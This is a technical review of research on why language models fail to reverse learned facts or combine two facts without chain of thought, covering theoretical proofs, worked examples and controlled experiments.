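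Bachmann and Nagarajan had already found and explained the failure. During training, a left-to-right model is given the correct earlier points when it predicts the next one, so after the first step it only has to look up which point is connected to the previous one. It can do this without learning to search for the goal, which leaves it no way to choose the first step. They had also found that the model did better if it had to predict several future points without being given the correct ones in between. Kitouni and colleagues credit them with a solution based on reversal as well, so the only new result was the success of uniform masking.

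This success does not follow directly from the factorization curse. Left-to-right training already makes the model predict the first step from the graph and the goal, as the test requires, and the model still fails. Explaining the failure requires the further claim that easy predictions later in the path can stop a model from learning the difficult one at the start. That claim about training objectives is reasonable, but it differs from the claim that models cannot make predictions they were never trained to make. The graph is also in the prompt, so the task does not involve recalling stored facts.

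### What the account predicted

The table compares the account with a simpler rival, the directional association account.

| Result | Does it follow from the training-objective account? | Was it known before June 2024? | Does the directional account also imply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right models fail reverse queries | Yes | Yes, since September 2023 | Yes |
| Token-by-token reversal fails for long names | Yes | Yes, from Golovneva and colleagues | No |
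| Reversal works if names stay intact | Yes | Yes, from Golovneva and colleagues | Yes |
| Fixed-rate masking does badly | For long names | Partly, from Allen-Zhu and Li's masked model | No |
| Uniform masking recovers names from birth dates alone | Yes | No | Only in part |
| Uniform masking solves the planning task | Only with a further assumption | The failure was known, but not this remedy | No |

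Golovneva and colleagues had also written out the chain rule in both directions, so the central idea was not entirely new. Kitouni and colleagues cite that work and thank several of its authors for discussions, so they probably had its results in mind when developing their own account. On Worrall's later view, the failure of token-by-token reversal still supports their account, because one can derive the failure by checking which predictions each text trains, without knowing the scores.

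The account also implies that uniform masking should reduce the need for varied wording in knowledge extraction, because it sometimes hides a person's other attributes and makes the model predict the employer from the name. In October 2025, Pan, Hahami and colleagues reported evidence for this in *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs*. They trained a left-to-right model to reconstruct texts from masked copies in its prompt, and it could then answer questions about the texts without having trained on paraphrases. Kitouni and colleagues had suggested only in general terms that training with masking might improve knowledge storage, but the more specific result follows from their account.

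### Two-hop questions and classification

Kitouni and colleagues do not discuss two-hop recall, and their account's implications for it are not obvious. In the earlier two-hop example, no text contains both Barrington and Lisbon, so no prediction order or masking pattern can train the model to predict one from the other. Taken literally, the account predicts that the model will fail the two-hop question and that uniform masking will not help.

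The literal reading is too strong, however, because practice often carries over to new wordings. The chain rule does not explain why it carries over to those but not to a combination of facts. Practice does not always carry over to new wordings, either. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a masked diffusion model correctly answered "Who is A's parent?" 92% of the time but "Whose child is A?" only 24% of the time, although both questions give A and ask for B.

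The account more definitely implies that putting both facts in one document should help, because the model then has to predict Lisbon with Barrington in its context. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reported this pattern in November 2024. But this account is not the only one that implies the pattern, since a model could also learn a direct association between two names that appear together.

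Other evidence suggests that reversal and two-hop recall need different remedies. Kassner and colleagues' masked model was good at reversing facts but no better than chance at combining them. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) later traced two-hop failure to what a network's upper layers learn, which does not depend on word order.

Classification is even harder for the account to explain. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had trouble saying whether a new person's birth month was even, although both steps (recalling the month and classifying it) ran forward and the models had practiced such questions on thousands of other people. Lack of practice on the new person's answer doesn't explain the failure, because models lack that practice on every test question, including those they get right.

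One could test this by teaching the same biographies to a left-to-right model and a model trained with uniform masking, checking that both can state each person's birth month, and then training both to say whether the month's number is even. The account gives no reason to expect masking to help, because masking adds no examples that link names to "even". If masking did help, the reason would more likely be a change in how the network represents the facts. This is possible, since Kitouni and colleagues found that uniform masking arranged entities in a more regular pattern inside the network than left-to-right training did.

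## May 2024: a proof from asymmetric weights, extended to two-hop inference

According to the directional association account, training on text with A before B strengthens only the route from A to B. This account began as a brief verbal sketch. In May 2024, Zhu, Huang and colleagues put it into mathematical form in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. They proved that two very simple language models learn facts in one order without learning the reverse, then used the same calculations to prove that one of these models fails two-hop questions. No other explanation of the reversal curse covers both failures so clearly with a single derivation.

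### A model that amounts to a table

The simpler model reads one token and predicts the next. Every token has a fixed vector, its embedding, and the only adjustable weights form a square matrix Θ. After the model reads x, the logit of y is

xᵀ Θ y,

where x and y stand for the two embeddings. The model is called bilinear because this expression is linear in each of them.

The math is easiest to follow when each embedding is all zeros except for a single 1. If the 1 is in position i for x and position j for y, the logit of y after x is Θᵢⱼ, the entry in row i and column j. The logit of x after y is a different entry, Θⱼᵢ. So Θ is a table with a row for each possible input token and a column for each token the model can predict.

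One gradient update on the pair (x, y), with step size η, adds

η x (y − ȳ)ᵀ

to Θ. Here ȳ is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them after x. Since x is zero everywhere except in position i, the update changes only row i. It raises Θᵢⱼ and lowers the other entries in that row. Θⱼᵢ is in row j, so it stays the same.

This fills a gap in the sketch by Berglund and colleagues, who called the update "myopic" but did not show why it does not help with the reverse query. In the bilinear model, the update changes the logit of x after y by η(y·x)((y − ȳ)·x), which is zero if the two embeddings are perpendicular. If their cosine similarity were 0.1, the reverse logit would rise only about 1% as much as the forward one in a large vocabulary. The argument therefore depends on different names having nearly perpendicular embeddings, as most did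 in the transformers that Zhu and colleagues trained.

For the general proof, they draw the embeddings at random, which makes them nearly perpendicular if they have enough dimensions. The training data contain every pair in both orders except one pair, which appears in only one order. Let L be the training loss and L_rev the loss on the missing reversed pair. With high probability, at every time t during training,

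L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the embeddings are large enough. With ε = 0.01, for example, training can cut L to a thousandth of its starting value while L_rev stays above 93% of its own.

The proof's guarantee requires embeddings with more than 10¹⁵ dimensions, even for a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two pairs. But the failure also appeared in experiments with small embeddings.

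### An example with four words

Suppose a language has only the words "Barrington", "Journey", "Lisbon" and "Melodies", and every entry in the table starts at zero. The model then gives each word a probability of 0.25, whatever the previous word was.

Now train it once on "Barrington Journey", with a step size of 1. In the Barrington row, the entry for "Journey" rises by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other three fall by 0.25. The probability of "Journey" after "Barrington" becomes

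e^0.75 / (e^0.75 + 3e^−0.25) = 2.117 / 4.453 = 0.475.

The Journey row still contains only zeros, so the probability of "Barrington" after "Journey" is still 0.25.

Next, train the model once on a separate text, "Journey Lisbon". The table now looks like this:

| Word read | Barrington | Journey | Lisbon | Melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Journey | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
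| Lisbon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Melodies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "Lisbon" is 0.475 after "Journey" but only about 0.175 after "Barrington". The first update made "Journey" more likely after "Barrington" and the other words less likely, which lowered "Lisbon" to that level. The second update did not change the Barrington row.

If the model writes out the middle word, it can use both rows. Its chance of going from "Barrington" to "Journey" and then to "Lisbon" is 0.475 × 0.475 = 0.226, already higher than the 0.175 chance of going straight to "Lisbon". With more training on the same two texts, the first chance approaches 1 and the second approaches zero.

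### The one-layer transformer

The second model is a transformer with one attention layer, which takes an entity and a relation as input and predicts another entity. A sentence might be "Barrington directed Journey", where each word is a single token, and the inverse relation ("was directed by") has its own token. Some pairs appear in both orders in training, so the model could learn that the two relations are inverses. The rest appear in only one order, and the model is tested on the other.

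The setup comes from an earlier analysis by Yuandong Tian, a co-author of this paper, and doesn't let the last token attend to itself. When the model predicts the third token, the last token is the relation, so it can attend only to the entity. The prediction therefore depends on a single row of a matrix, as before. Zhu and colleagues call this matrix Y and start all its entries at zero.

They prove that the probability of the right answer approaches 1 for every sentence in the training set. For a reversed sentence that was not in the training set, the probability never rises above 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. This is because, as in the four-word example, no update changed the row for "Journey" if it never came first in a training sentence.

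A model that ignores the relation will output "Journey" after "Barrington" and any verb. It therefore answers reworded forward queries correctly, but only because it gives the same answer to every question about Barrington. If the training set also included her birthplace, the model could not learn both facts. The theorem reproduces the contrast between paraphrases and reversals, but it doesn't really explain why models can answer paraphrased questions.

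A longer version of the proof represents the relation with two tokens, so attention has to pick out the entity. This version needs further assumptions, including that the attention weights change much more slowly than the other weights.

### The theorem about two-hop questions

For two-hop questions, Zhu and colleagues use the same transformer with two new relations, a direct one (→) and an indirect one (⇝). The training set contains A → B and B → C for every triple of entities, always as separate sentences. For some triples it also contains A ⇝ C, and the test asks for this link in the remaining ones. As training continues, the probabilities for these behave as follows:

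- p(B | A →) approaches 1.
- p(C | B →) approaches 1.
- p(C | A ⇝) stays at or below 1/M.

They call this property intransitivity, because larger weights from A to B and from B to C do not produce a larger weight from A to C. They conclude that the model needs chain of thought.

The proof takes only a few lines because it relies almost entirely on the earlier result about rows. But in this model the two-hop failure has a simpler cause, which Zhu and colleagues do not discuss. The model's output does not depend on the relation, so it gives the same answer after "A →" as after "A ⇝". If it has learned to answer B to the direct question, it will also answer B to the two-hop question. No setting of the weights could get both right, so the theorem would hold for any method of training.

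The reversal theorem doesn't have this weakness. A and B have separate rows, so there are weights that answer both the forward and the reverse query, but ordinary training fails to find them. Zhu and colleagues present their work as an analysis of training, unlike earlier work on what transformers can express. That description fits the reversal theorem much better than the two-hop one. In the two-hop setup, the model could not learn even the triples whose indirect link was in the training set, since at best it could split its probability evenly between B and C.

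### Deeper networks

The experiments are better evidence, because they used full transformers that can take the relation into account. For reversal, Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model with a vocabulary of 800. The 340 training sequences consisted of 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order only. They used the reverses of those 60 pairs for validation.

After 3,000 passes through the data, the network had learned the training sequences almost perfectly. On the validation sequences, it did no better than random guessing, averaged over ten runs. Consistent with this, the logits for the untrained order were close to zero. The result also held with 12 or 48 layers, with vocabularies from 20 to 2,000 tokens, and with names up to three tokens long.

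An experiment in the paper's appendix tested two-hop questions with the same architecture. The 540 training sequences covered all three links of 140 triples but only the two direct links of another 60. The network learned the training sequences, including the 140 indirect links, but again could only guess on the 60 indirect links it had not seen. It had 24 layers, enough to do one lookup after another, so this failure does not follow from the one-layer theorem. The failure may instead reflect the small training set, since a network can memorize 140 indirect links more easily than it can learn a general way to combine facts.

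In one variation, the network did answer two-hop questions it had not been trained on. Zhu and colleagues gave each entity two tokens, a letter for its type and a number shared by all three members of a triple, as in A7, B7 and C7. The network may not have used the bridge entity, because it could answer by copying the number and changing the letter. Still, the result shows that the usual failure depends heavily on the entities having nothing in common.

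### The assumptions

The value 1/M comes from starting all the weights at zero. A row that training never updates keeps its starting values, and if those are all zero, every token is equally likely. In a model pretrained on a large part of the web, the rows start from other values, and related names may no longer have perpendicular embeddings. The bilinear theorem allows pretrained weights, but only if the probabilities of the new facts start close to chance and the embeddings are still random.

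One-token names also matter, because if "Daphne Barrington" and "Daphne Hawthorne" share a token, an update on one can affect the other. A one-layer model cannot look up B and then use the result to look up C, so it can reach the right answer only through a direct link from A to C.

Zhu and colleagues also simplify the attention layer. A real layer multiplies its input by a value matrix and then by an output matrix, and they merge the two into one. The merged version can express exactly the same functions, but training leads the two versions to different solutions, as Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper.

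Their task resembles a two-hop question. Each of 80 people lives in one of 20 cities, and everyone in a city speaks the same language. The training data gave every person's city, but the language of only one resident per city. Both versions of a one-layer transformer learned this data. The version with separate matrices also inferred the languages of the other 60 people, while the merged version could not.

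The explanation is that many weight matrices fit the training data equally well, and gradient descent tends to favor some of them. Suppose a table gives Alice a 1 for both Paris and French, and gives Raul a 1 for Paris and an unknown value u for French. Training the merged version favors the smallest sum of squared entries, which sets u to 0. Training the separate matrices favors the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and tends to be low when rows resemble each other. Here the nuclear norm is √5 ≈ 2.24 when u = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when u = 1, so the model infers that Raul speaks French. Huang and colleagues showed that larger language models make such inferences even when there is no meaningful connection between the facts, such as where people live and which programming language they use.

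Huang and colleagues' proof for the merged version also resolves part of the objection to the two-hop theorem. In their model the relation affects the prediction, so direct and indirect questions no longer conflict, but the merged version still gives every language the same probability. Intransitivity is therefore more than a side effect of ignoring the relation. It does depend on merging the matrices, a simplification they advise treating with caution.

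The reversal result is less fragile in this respect. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that a one-layer transformer trained only on forward facts cannot pick the right name for a reverse query, even if its matrices are separate. It can if the training data also map each entity to itself. The proof assumes that the forward and inverse relations are exact opposites, which a real model would have to learn.

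### Whether the two-hop failure was a prediction

The two-hop theorem did not predict the failure in advance, because the failure was already known, and Zhu and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li for it. The theorem has a better claim to be use-novel, because the one-layer setup came from earlier work on how transformers learn to predict tokens, and the reversal theorem uses no results about two-hop questions. Someone with only the result about rows could have derived the two-hop theorem. It still counts for less than it might, because a model that cannot distinguish the two questions was bound to fail.

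In April 2023, before the reversal curse had a name, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) also derived much the same result in *Why think step by step?*, a paper on why chain of thought helps language models. They considered a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before, and training texts that show only two neighbors together. They proved that, under their assumptions, the best model for such data gives every value the same probability when it predicts one variable directly from a distant one. Its estimates get closer to the truth when it works through the variables in between.

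The uniform answer again depends on an assumption about what the model predicts by default. Prystawski and colleagues add a penalty that pulls all predictions toward uniformity, which serves the same purpose as starting from zero weights. Without it, the training loss would not constrain predictions for pairs that never occur together. In practice, they found that trained models tended to default to each value's overall frequency.

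Their training texts listed the variables in random order, so the model practiced every link in both directions. It still failed on distant pairs, so the two-hop failure does not require any asymmetry between directions. The four-word table supports the same conclusion. If the table had to be symmetric, training on "Barrington Journey" would also teach the model to go from "Journey" to "Barrington", and the reversal curse would disappear. But the entry for "Lisbon" in the Barrington row would still never rise. Kassner and colleagues' BERT behaved similarly, in that it could reverse facts but not combine them.

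Asymmetric weights therefore explain the reversal curse but not two-hop failure. The two theorems share a more basic premise, that training on one ordered pair of entities does not help the model with any other pair. This is the strict form of the directional association account, which holds that a model can produce B in response to A only if B has followed A in a training text. Zhu and colleagues state it more cautiously, writing that a model "might need to see" B follow A in training.

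### What the strict account forbids

The strict account makes predictions that could easily be proved wrong, which is a strength. It predicts that a model cannot answer a reverse query about a fact it saw in only one order, even if it saw many other facts in both orders. It also predicts that if the first and last entities in a two-hop question never appeared in the same training text, the model can give a correct direct answer only by chance, and practice on other two-hop questions will not help. Zhu and colleagues point out that putting both facts in one training text should help, but the training-objective account predicts this too.

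Researchers later found both kinds of success that the theorems rule out, in controlled tests of two-hop recall and in transformers that learned to reverse facts. The theorems still hold for the models they describe, but these successes count against the further claim that large language models fail for the same reason, unless overlap between the entities or some detail of the training data explains them.

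## 2024 and 2025: controlled tests of two-hop recall

Zhu and colleagues' intransitivity theorem suggests that a model can answer a two-hop question by going directly from A to C only if C has followed A in some training text. GPT-3 answered many two-hop questions in 2022, but the answers may have appeared in its training data, or it may have produced them from loose associations. To test the claim, researchers had to know what a model's training data contained, or at least examine its internal computations while it answered.

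### Signs of two steps in ordinary models

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (February 2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for the two steps inside Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. (Co-author Nora Kassner had led the 2020 study of BERT.) A typical prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

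To detect the first step, they measured how strongly the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" pointed to Stevie Wonder's name, then repeated the measurement for the same name with "the singer of 'Thriller'". At the best layer, the matching description gave the higher value in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, where chance would give 50%.

For the second step, they shifted the model's internal state slightly toward Stevie Wonder and checked whether its prediction became more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64% of cases for the smallest model and 61% for the largest. So larger models were better at finding the bridge entity but not at using it, which may be why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size.

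The results depended heavily on the kind of question. The abstract reports that for some kinds, the models used the two-step route on more than 80% of prompts. The detailed results used a lower threshold of 80% for each step, or 64% for both together, and 12 of the 52 kinds passed it in the largest model. These figures measure tendencies inside the network, not how often the models answered correctly. Llama 2's training data were not public and could have included texts that mention both "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother.

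### Combining facts after long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (May 2024), Wang, Yue and colleagues controlled all of the training data by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each fact linked one entity to another, chosen at random, by one of 200 relations.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on all the single facts and on two-hop facts built from 95% of them. The training data included 7.2 two-hop facts for each single fact. About nineteen other facts could follow each single fact, so this was a little over a third of the possible two-hop facts, and they used others as a test. The remaining 5% of single facts never appeared in any two-hop example, which allowed a harder test.

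After about 14,000 steps, the model had learned its training data almost perfectly but had never scored above 9.2% on the held-back two-hop questions. Wang and colleagues kept training it for about fifty times as long, and accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a kind of delayed improvement called grokking. In the harder test, accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

This success contradicts the strict claim. Because the links were random, the first and last entities of a held-out question had rarely appeared in the same training text. The model still answered almost all of these questions correctly, because training on other two-hop questions had taught it to combine facts.

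To find out how the model reached its answers, Wang and colleagues replaced internal states one at a time and checked whether the answer changed, much as Meng and colleagues had done. The lower layers retrieved the bridge entity, and the upper layers used it to retrieve the answer. A fact must therefore be stored in the lower layers to serve as the first step, and stored again in the upper layers to serve as the second.

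The two-step solution still requires less storage than memorizing the answers. It needs at most two entries for each single fact, whereas a network that memorizes every two-hop fact stores 1 + 7.2 = 8.2. Wang and colleagues argue that training finds the memorizing solution first and then gradually moves toward the two-step one, partly because of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay sped up the change, as this explanation implies.

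The long delay is not essential. With 18 two-hop facts for each single fact, the model reached 96.7% accuracy before it had finished learning its training data, although at that ratio the data contained nearly all possible two-hop facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that a network can learn the two-step solution without grokking.

The need for two copies also explains why the model failed the harder test. It still found the bridge entity in those questions, but the second fact had never served as a second step during training, so nothing in training had led the network to store a copy of it in the upper layers. Accuracy improved when Wang and colleagues let layers share weights, so that one copy could serve both steps.

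Grosse and colleagues' explanation of reversal already implied much of this, because on their account a model reaches the bridge entity too late to use a fact stored only in its lower layers. But Wang and colleagues found the two copies by tracing their own network, not by working from that explanation.

### Comparing stored attributes

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on comparison. They gave 1,000 entities 20 attributes each, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 values. The model learned all the values. For 90% of these values, it also saw example comparisons, such as which of two entities is younger. This time, long training enabled the model to compare even the values that had never appeared in a comparison.

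The network looked up both values in parallel in its lower layers and compared them in its upper layers. Neither lookup depended on the result of the other, so one copy of each fact was enough.

Allen-Zhu and Li reported in September 2023 that models were bad at comparing attributes they had stored. Wang and colleagues cite that failure at the start of their paper, and their result shows that it is not a fixed limit of transformers. The result does not show what was missing in the earlier experiment, because the two experiments differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues' twenty values allow 400 ordered pairs, while Allen-Zhu and Li's hundred majors allow 10,000. Allen-Zhu and Li's model reached 85.6% on the twelve birth months, which allow only 144 pairs. Allen-Zhu and Li also added the comparisons after the model had learned the biographies, whereas Wang and colleagues mixed facts and comparisons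 from the start and trained for far longer.

Nobody had used an explanation of the reversal curse to predict that models would generalize on comparison but not on two-hop recall. Under the storage-format account, success depends only on whether the model can retrieve each fact, which it could in both tasks. The strict directional account implies failure in both. Grosse and colleagues' explanation is compatible with the difference, because comparison never requires the network to look up a fact about an entity it has only just identified.

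In a more difficult version, Wang and colleagues withheld the values of some entities and trained the model only on how these entities compared with others. The model worked out most of the missing values and correctly answered 99.3% of questions comparing two entities whose values had been withheld. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, where guessing would score 33.3%. For this task, storing facts in the weights worked better than putting them in the prompt, the opposite of what Berglund and colleagues had found for reversal.

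### Whether the second fact comes too late

Large models might fail for the same reason as Wang and colleagues' small one. In *Hopping Too Late* (June 2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this idea on six Llama and Pythia models, with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They dropped any question that a model still answered correctly without the song title or without the word "performer", since a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may not need to recall John Lennon. They then compared the questions a model got right with those it got wrong despite answering both component questions correctly.

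Biran and colleagues copied the model's internal state at each layer into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. When the question asked for the spouse of a song's performer, John Lennon typically appeared in the early layers, at the end of the song title, and Yoko Ono appeared in later layers, at the end of the question. They suggest that when a model fails, it may have identified Lennon only after the layers that store whom he married.

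The timing gives this idea mixed support. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not. The gap was tiny in the smallest Llama 2 model, and in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

A more direct test, called back-patching, gives the model a second chance to use its early layers:

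1. Run the question and record the internal state at one position in a later layer.
2. Run the question again, but insert the recorded state at the same position in an earlier layer.
3. Let the model continue from there and see whether it now gives the right answer.

Depending on the model and the position, this corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures. A failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, so some of these successes may be luck. The figures are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the second step came too late.

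Feng, Russell and Steinhardt provided stronger evidence in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (December 2024) by controlling where a model could store a new fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, a model with 32 layers, on twenty facts that could each be combined with a fact from its pretraining. In one dataset, the model was trained on the fact that John Doe lives in Tokyo, then tested on what language people speak in his city, which uses the new fact as the first step. In another, it was trained on the fact that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo, then tested on who is the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple, which uses the new fact as the second step.

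They then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so that their weights could not change. The scores below are the average number of wrong answers the model rated above the right one. A perfect score is 0, and guessing gives 9.5.

| Frozen layers | New fact as first step | New fact as second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.25 | 9.50 |

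The model still learned the new facts perfectly with either group of layers frozen, so it could store a fact in early or late layers. As the layer explanation implies, an early copy helped mainly with the first step and a late copy with the second. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* later found two similar routes for recalling fine-tuned facts, one at the entity's own tokens and one at the end of the prompt. Feng and colleagues conclude that an edit should change a fact throughout the network, unlike ROME, which changes one layer.

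### Two invented facts

In all of Feng and colleagues' questions, the model had already learned one of the two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans, who had all worked on the original reversal curse paper, had tested questions where both facts were new in *The Two-Hop Curse* (November 2024). They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts of each chain in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included two-hop questions with answers, both with and without chain of thought. They tested the model on the other 243 chains.

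Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On the test chains, the models answered questions about single facts well and could usually combine the facts if they wrote out the steps. Without chain of thought, their accuracy at combining facts was at chance. In the two models where loss could be measured, the loss on the right answer was nearly the same as on an answer taken from another test question, so even the output probabilities did not favor the right city.

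Wang and colleagues' account already implied this failure. None of the facts in the test chains had appeared in a two-hop example, like the 5% of facts that Wang and colleagues had held out. The 450 practice chains also provided only 0.5 two-hop facts per single fact, compared with 7.2 in the earlier experiment. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this may have put too little pressure on the models to learn to combine facts.

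Accuracy rose above chance when both facts of a chain always appeared in the same training document, as the strict directional account and the training-objective account both imply. Balesni and colleagues put the facts in the order of the chain to avoid the reversal curse. Llama 3 could also answer some two-hop questions directly when its prompt contained the facts, mixed with facts from ten other chains.

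They also tested whether layer order caused the failures. If the model stored facts in random layers, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so wrong order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. They forced the right order by training the first facts only into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts only into layers 12 to 24, before training all layers on two-hop questions. The loss on the test questions improved only slightly and stayed close to chance. This is the best evidence that layer order is not the whole explanation, although the staged training also made the models worse at recalling single facts.

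They also tried rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10 while it read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that two-hop recall fails because of how a model represents the bridge entity. Learning "Russ's spouse is Hay" trains the model to output the name "Hay", while learning "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to respond when that name is in its input. The internal state that produces "Hay" as the next word may not work for looking up facts about Hay. If so, storing the second fact in a higher layer won't help, because the lookup would still need a different input. Chain of thought solves the problem because the model writes out the name and can then use it as input.

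They also tested nine large models on real facts, using Biran and colleagues' questions. Without chain of thought, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters got no questions right in about half the categories, even though it could recall the component facts. From all these results, they concluded in the first version of the paper that language models lack a general ability to combine facts without writing out the steps.

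### One invented fact and one familiar fact

A month later, Feng and colleagues reported results that did not fit that conclusion. OLMo-7B combined new facts with old ones perfectly when the new fact was the first step, and much better than chance when it was the second. Balesni and colleagues added a test of this kind when they revised their paper in 2025 and renamed it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Accuracy was still at chance when both facts were invented, but about 20% when one was invented and the other natural.

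The revised paper concludes that language models can combine facts without chain of thought. It also warns that an artificial experiment can produce a failure that would not occur with ordinary knowledge, and that memorized answers can make a model appear to combine facts when it does not. The original result for two invented facts still holds, but it no longer supports the general claim that models cannot combine facts without chain of thought.

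The bridge entity may account for the difference. In Feng and colleagues' questions, it was always a famous city. The model had often seen such cities both as answers and as the subjects of further facts, but it had never seen Hay as a person before fine-tuning. Extensive training on cities in both roles could have taught the model to use the "Tokyo" it produces in the same way as the "Tokyo" it reads. This would fit the mismatch that Balesni and colleagues propose, but neither study isolates this effect, because models have also seen natural facts more often and in more contexts than invented ones.

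Familiarity with a fact may not be enough either, since *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found that models can recall some facts without being able to draw further inferences from them. Later generalization was easier to predict from whether a simple linear rule could read a fact from the network before fine-tuning than from whether the model could recall it.

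Feng and colleagues proposed that a model learns to use stored facts when it is trained on the consequences of those facts after the facts themselves. If it has learned that someone lives in Tokyo and is later trained on a text saying that this person speaks Japanese, it can reduce its loss by retrieving the city and inferring the language. If the consequence comes first, there is no stored fact to retrieve, so the model can only memorize the consequence. The order of the training texts should therefore affect whether the model learns to use the facts it has stored.

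To test this, they assigned a random animal to each of twenty cities and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal was the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model trained on both kinds of sentence about 80 people and then learned only the "dax" facts about 20 new people. It was much better at inferring the new people's animals if the earlier training had presented the "dax" sentences first, or mixed the two kinds, than if it had presented the "wug" sentences first.

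This is the clearest successful prediction in these experiments. The training-objective account does not predict this result, because the model trained on the same texts, and so on the same predictions, in all three orders.

In a second test, Feng and colleagues tried to transfer the ability from one model to another. They took a model that had learned the facts and then their consequences, and calculated how its weights had changed during the second stage. They added this change to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy then tended to name the animals that matched its own cities, and its average score improved from 9.13 to 1.13, where 0 is perfect. Adding the weight change from training on the consequences alone improved the score only to 8.38.

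Both effects were weaker in three other models and depended on the learning rate. The model trained on the consequences first also generalized a little, so there must be a way to learn the skill that the hypothesis doesn't account for.

### What carried over from reversal

The two-hop curse is named after the reversal curse, and an explanation of the reversal curse also led to the experiment. In the first version of their paper, the researchers cite Zhu and colleagues and suggest that reversal may fail because transformers process and retrieve information only from lower layers to upper ones. They then ask what else this might prevent. The explanation did not lead them to expect the result, however, since they say in their abstract that the complete failure surprised them. The other groups drew more on Press and colleagues' findings and on the failure of edits to spread.

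Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a 24-layer network had almost the same design as the one with invented chains. Both provided half as many two-hop examples as there were single facts in the practice chains, and both tested the network on facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example. Wang and colleagues' network also failed this kind of test, even though it had learned to combine other facts almost perfectly. Failing such a test is therefore not evidence that a network cannot connect A to C without a text that contains both.

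Zhu and colleagues' theorem assumes entities with nothing in common, whereas "Tokyo" and "Japanese" clearly have a lot in common. That difference might explain the results for questions about languages, but not those for the animals that Feng and colleagues assigned at random or for Wang and colleagues' random links. The findings are still consistent with the weaker claim that learning two facts separately does not automatically enable a model to combine them.

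Feng and colleagues mention reversal only as a case where models fail to generalize, but their framework suggests how it differs from two-hop recall. The network can use a stored fact only if something supplies the input that triggers it. In a two-hop question, the first lookup can supply that input, because once the network has retrieved "Tokyo", it can look up facts about Tokyo. In a reverse query, the required input is the answer itself. A model that learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" would need her name to retrieve that fact.

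Sharing weights between layers could help to distinguish these explanations. If Grosse and colleagues are right, it should reduce failures on both reverse queries and two-hop questions. If reversal fails because the trigger is missing, it should help only with two-hop questions, because a fact triggered by Barrington's name would still not be triggered by the title, even if the layers shared one copy of it. Wang and colleagues tried shared weights on two-hop questions but not on reverse queries.

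## October 2024 to 2026: results that separated the explanations of reversal

By the autumn of 2024, the main explanations of the reversal curse all implied that a left-to-right model trained on "A is B" would fail the reverse query, and that adding the reversed fact to the training text would help. Because they agreed on these best-known results, other evidence was needed to choose between them. Over the next year and a half, researchers reported two kinds of result on which the explanations disagree. Some models reversed a fact they had seen in only one order, and some failed a query that ran forward.

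### Recall that starts from names

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the people Berglund and colleagues had invented. Some facts put the name first and others put the description first. The researchers then gave each description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from. These are the ranges across the six models:

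| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on multiple choice.

The directional association account explains the result in the first row. The options put the right name in the prompt, so the model can use forward queries to recall each candidate's description and pick the candidate whose description matches. Lin, Fu and colleagues take the result as evidence that models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person. But the result may show only that the forward association works when the prompt contains the name.

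The second row is much stranger. These models could name the person when asked directly, but they chose more or less at random when the right name was one of four options. Under the directional account, they should have succeeded, because they had been trained to produce the name from the description, and the question supplied the description.

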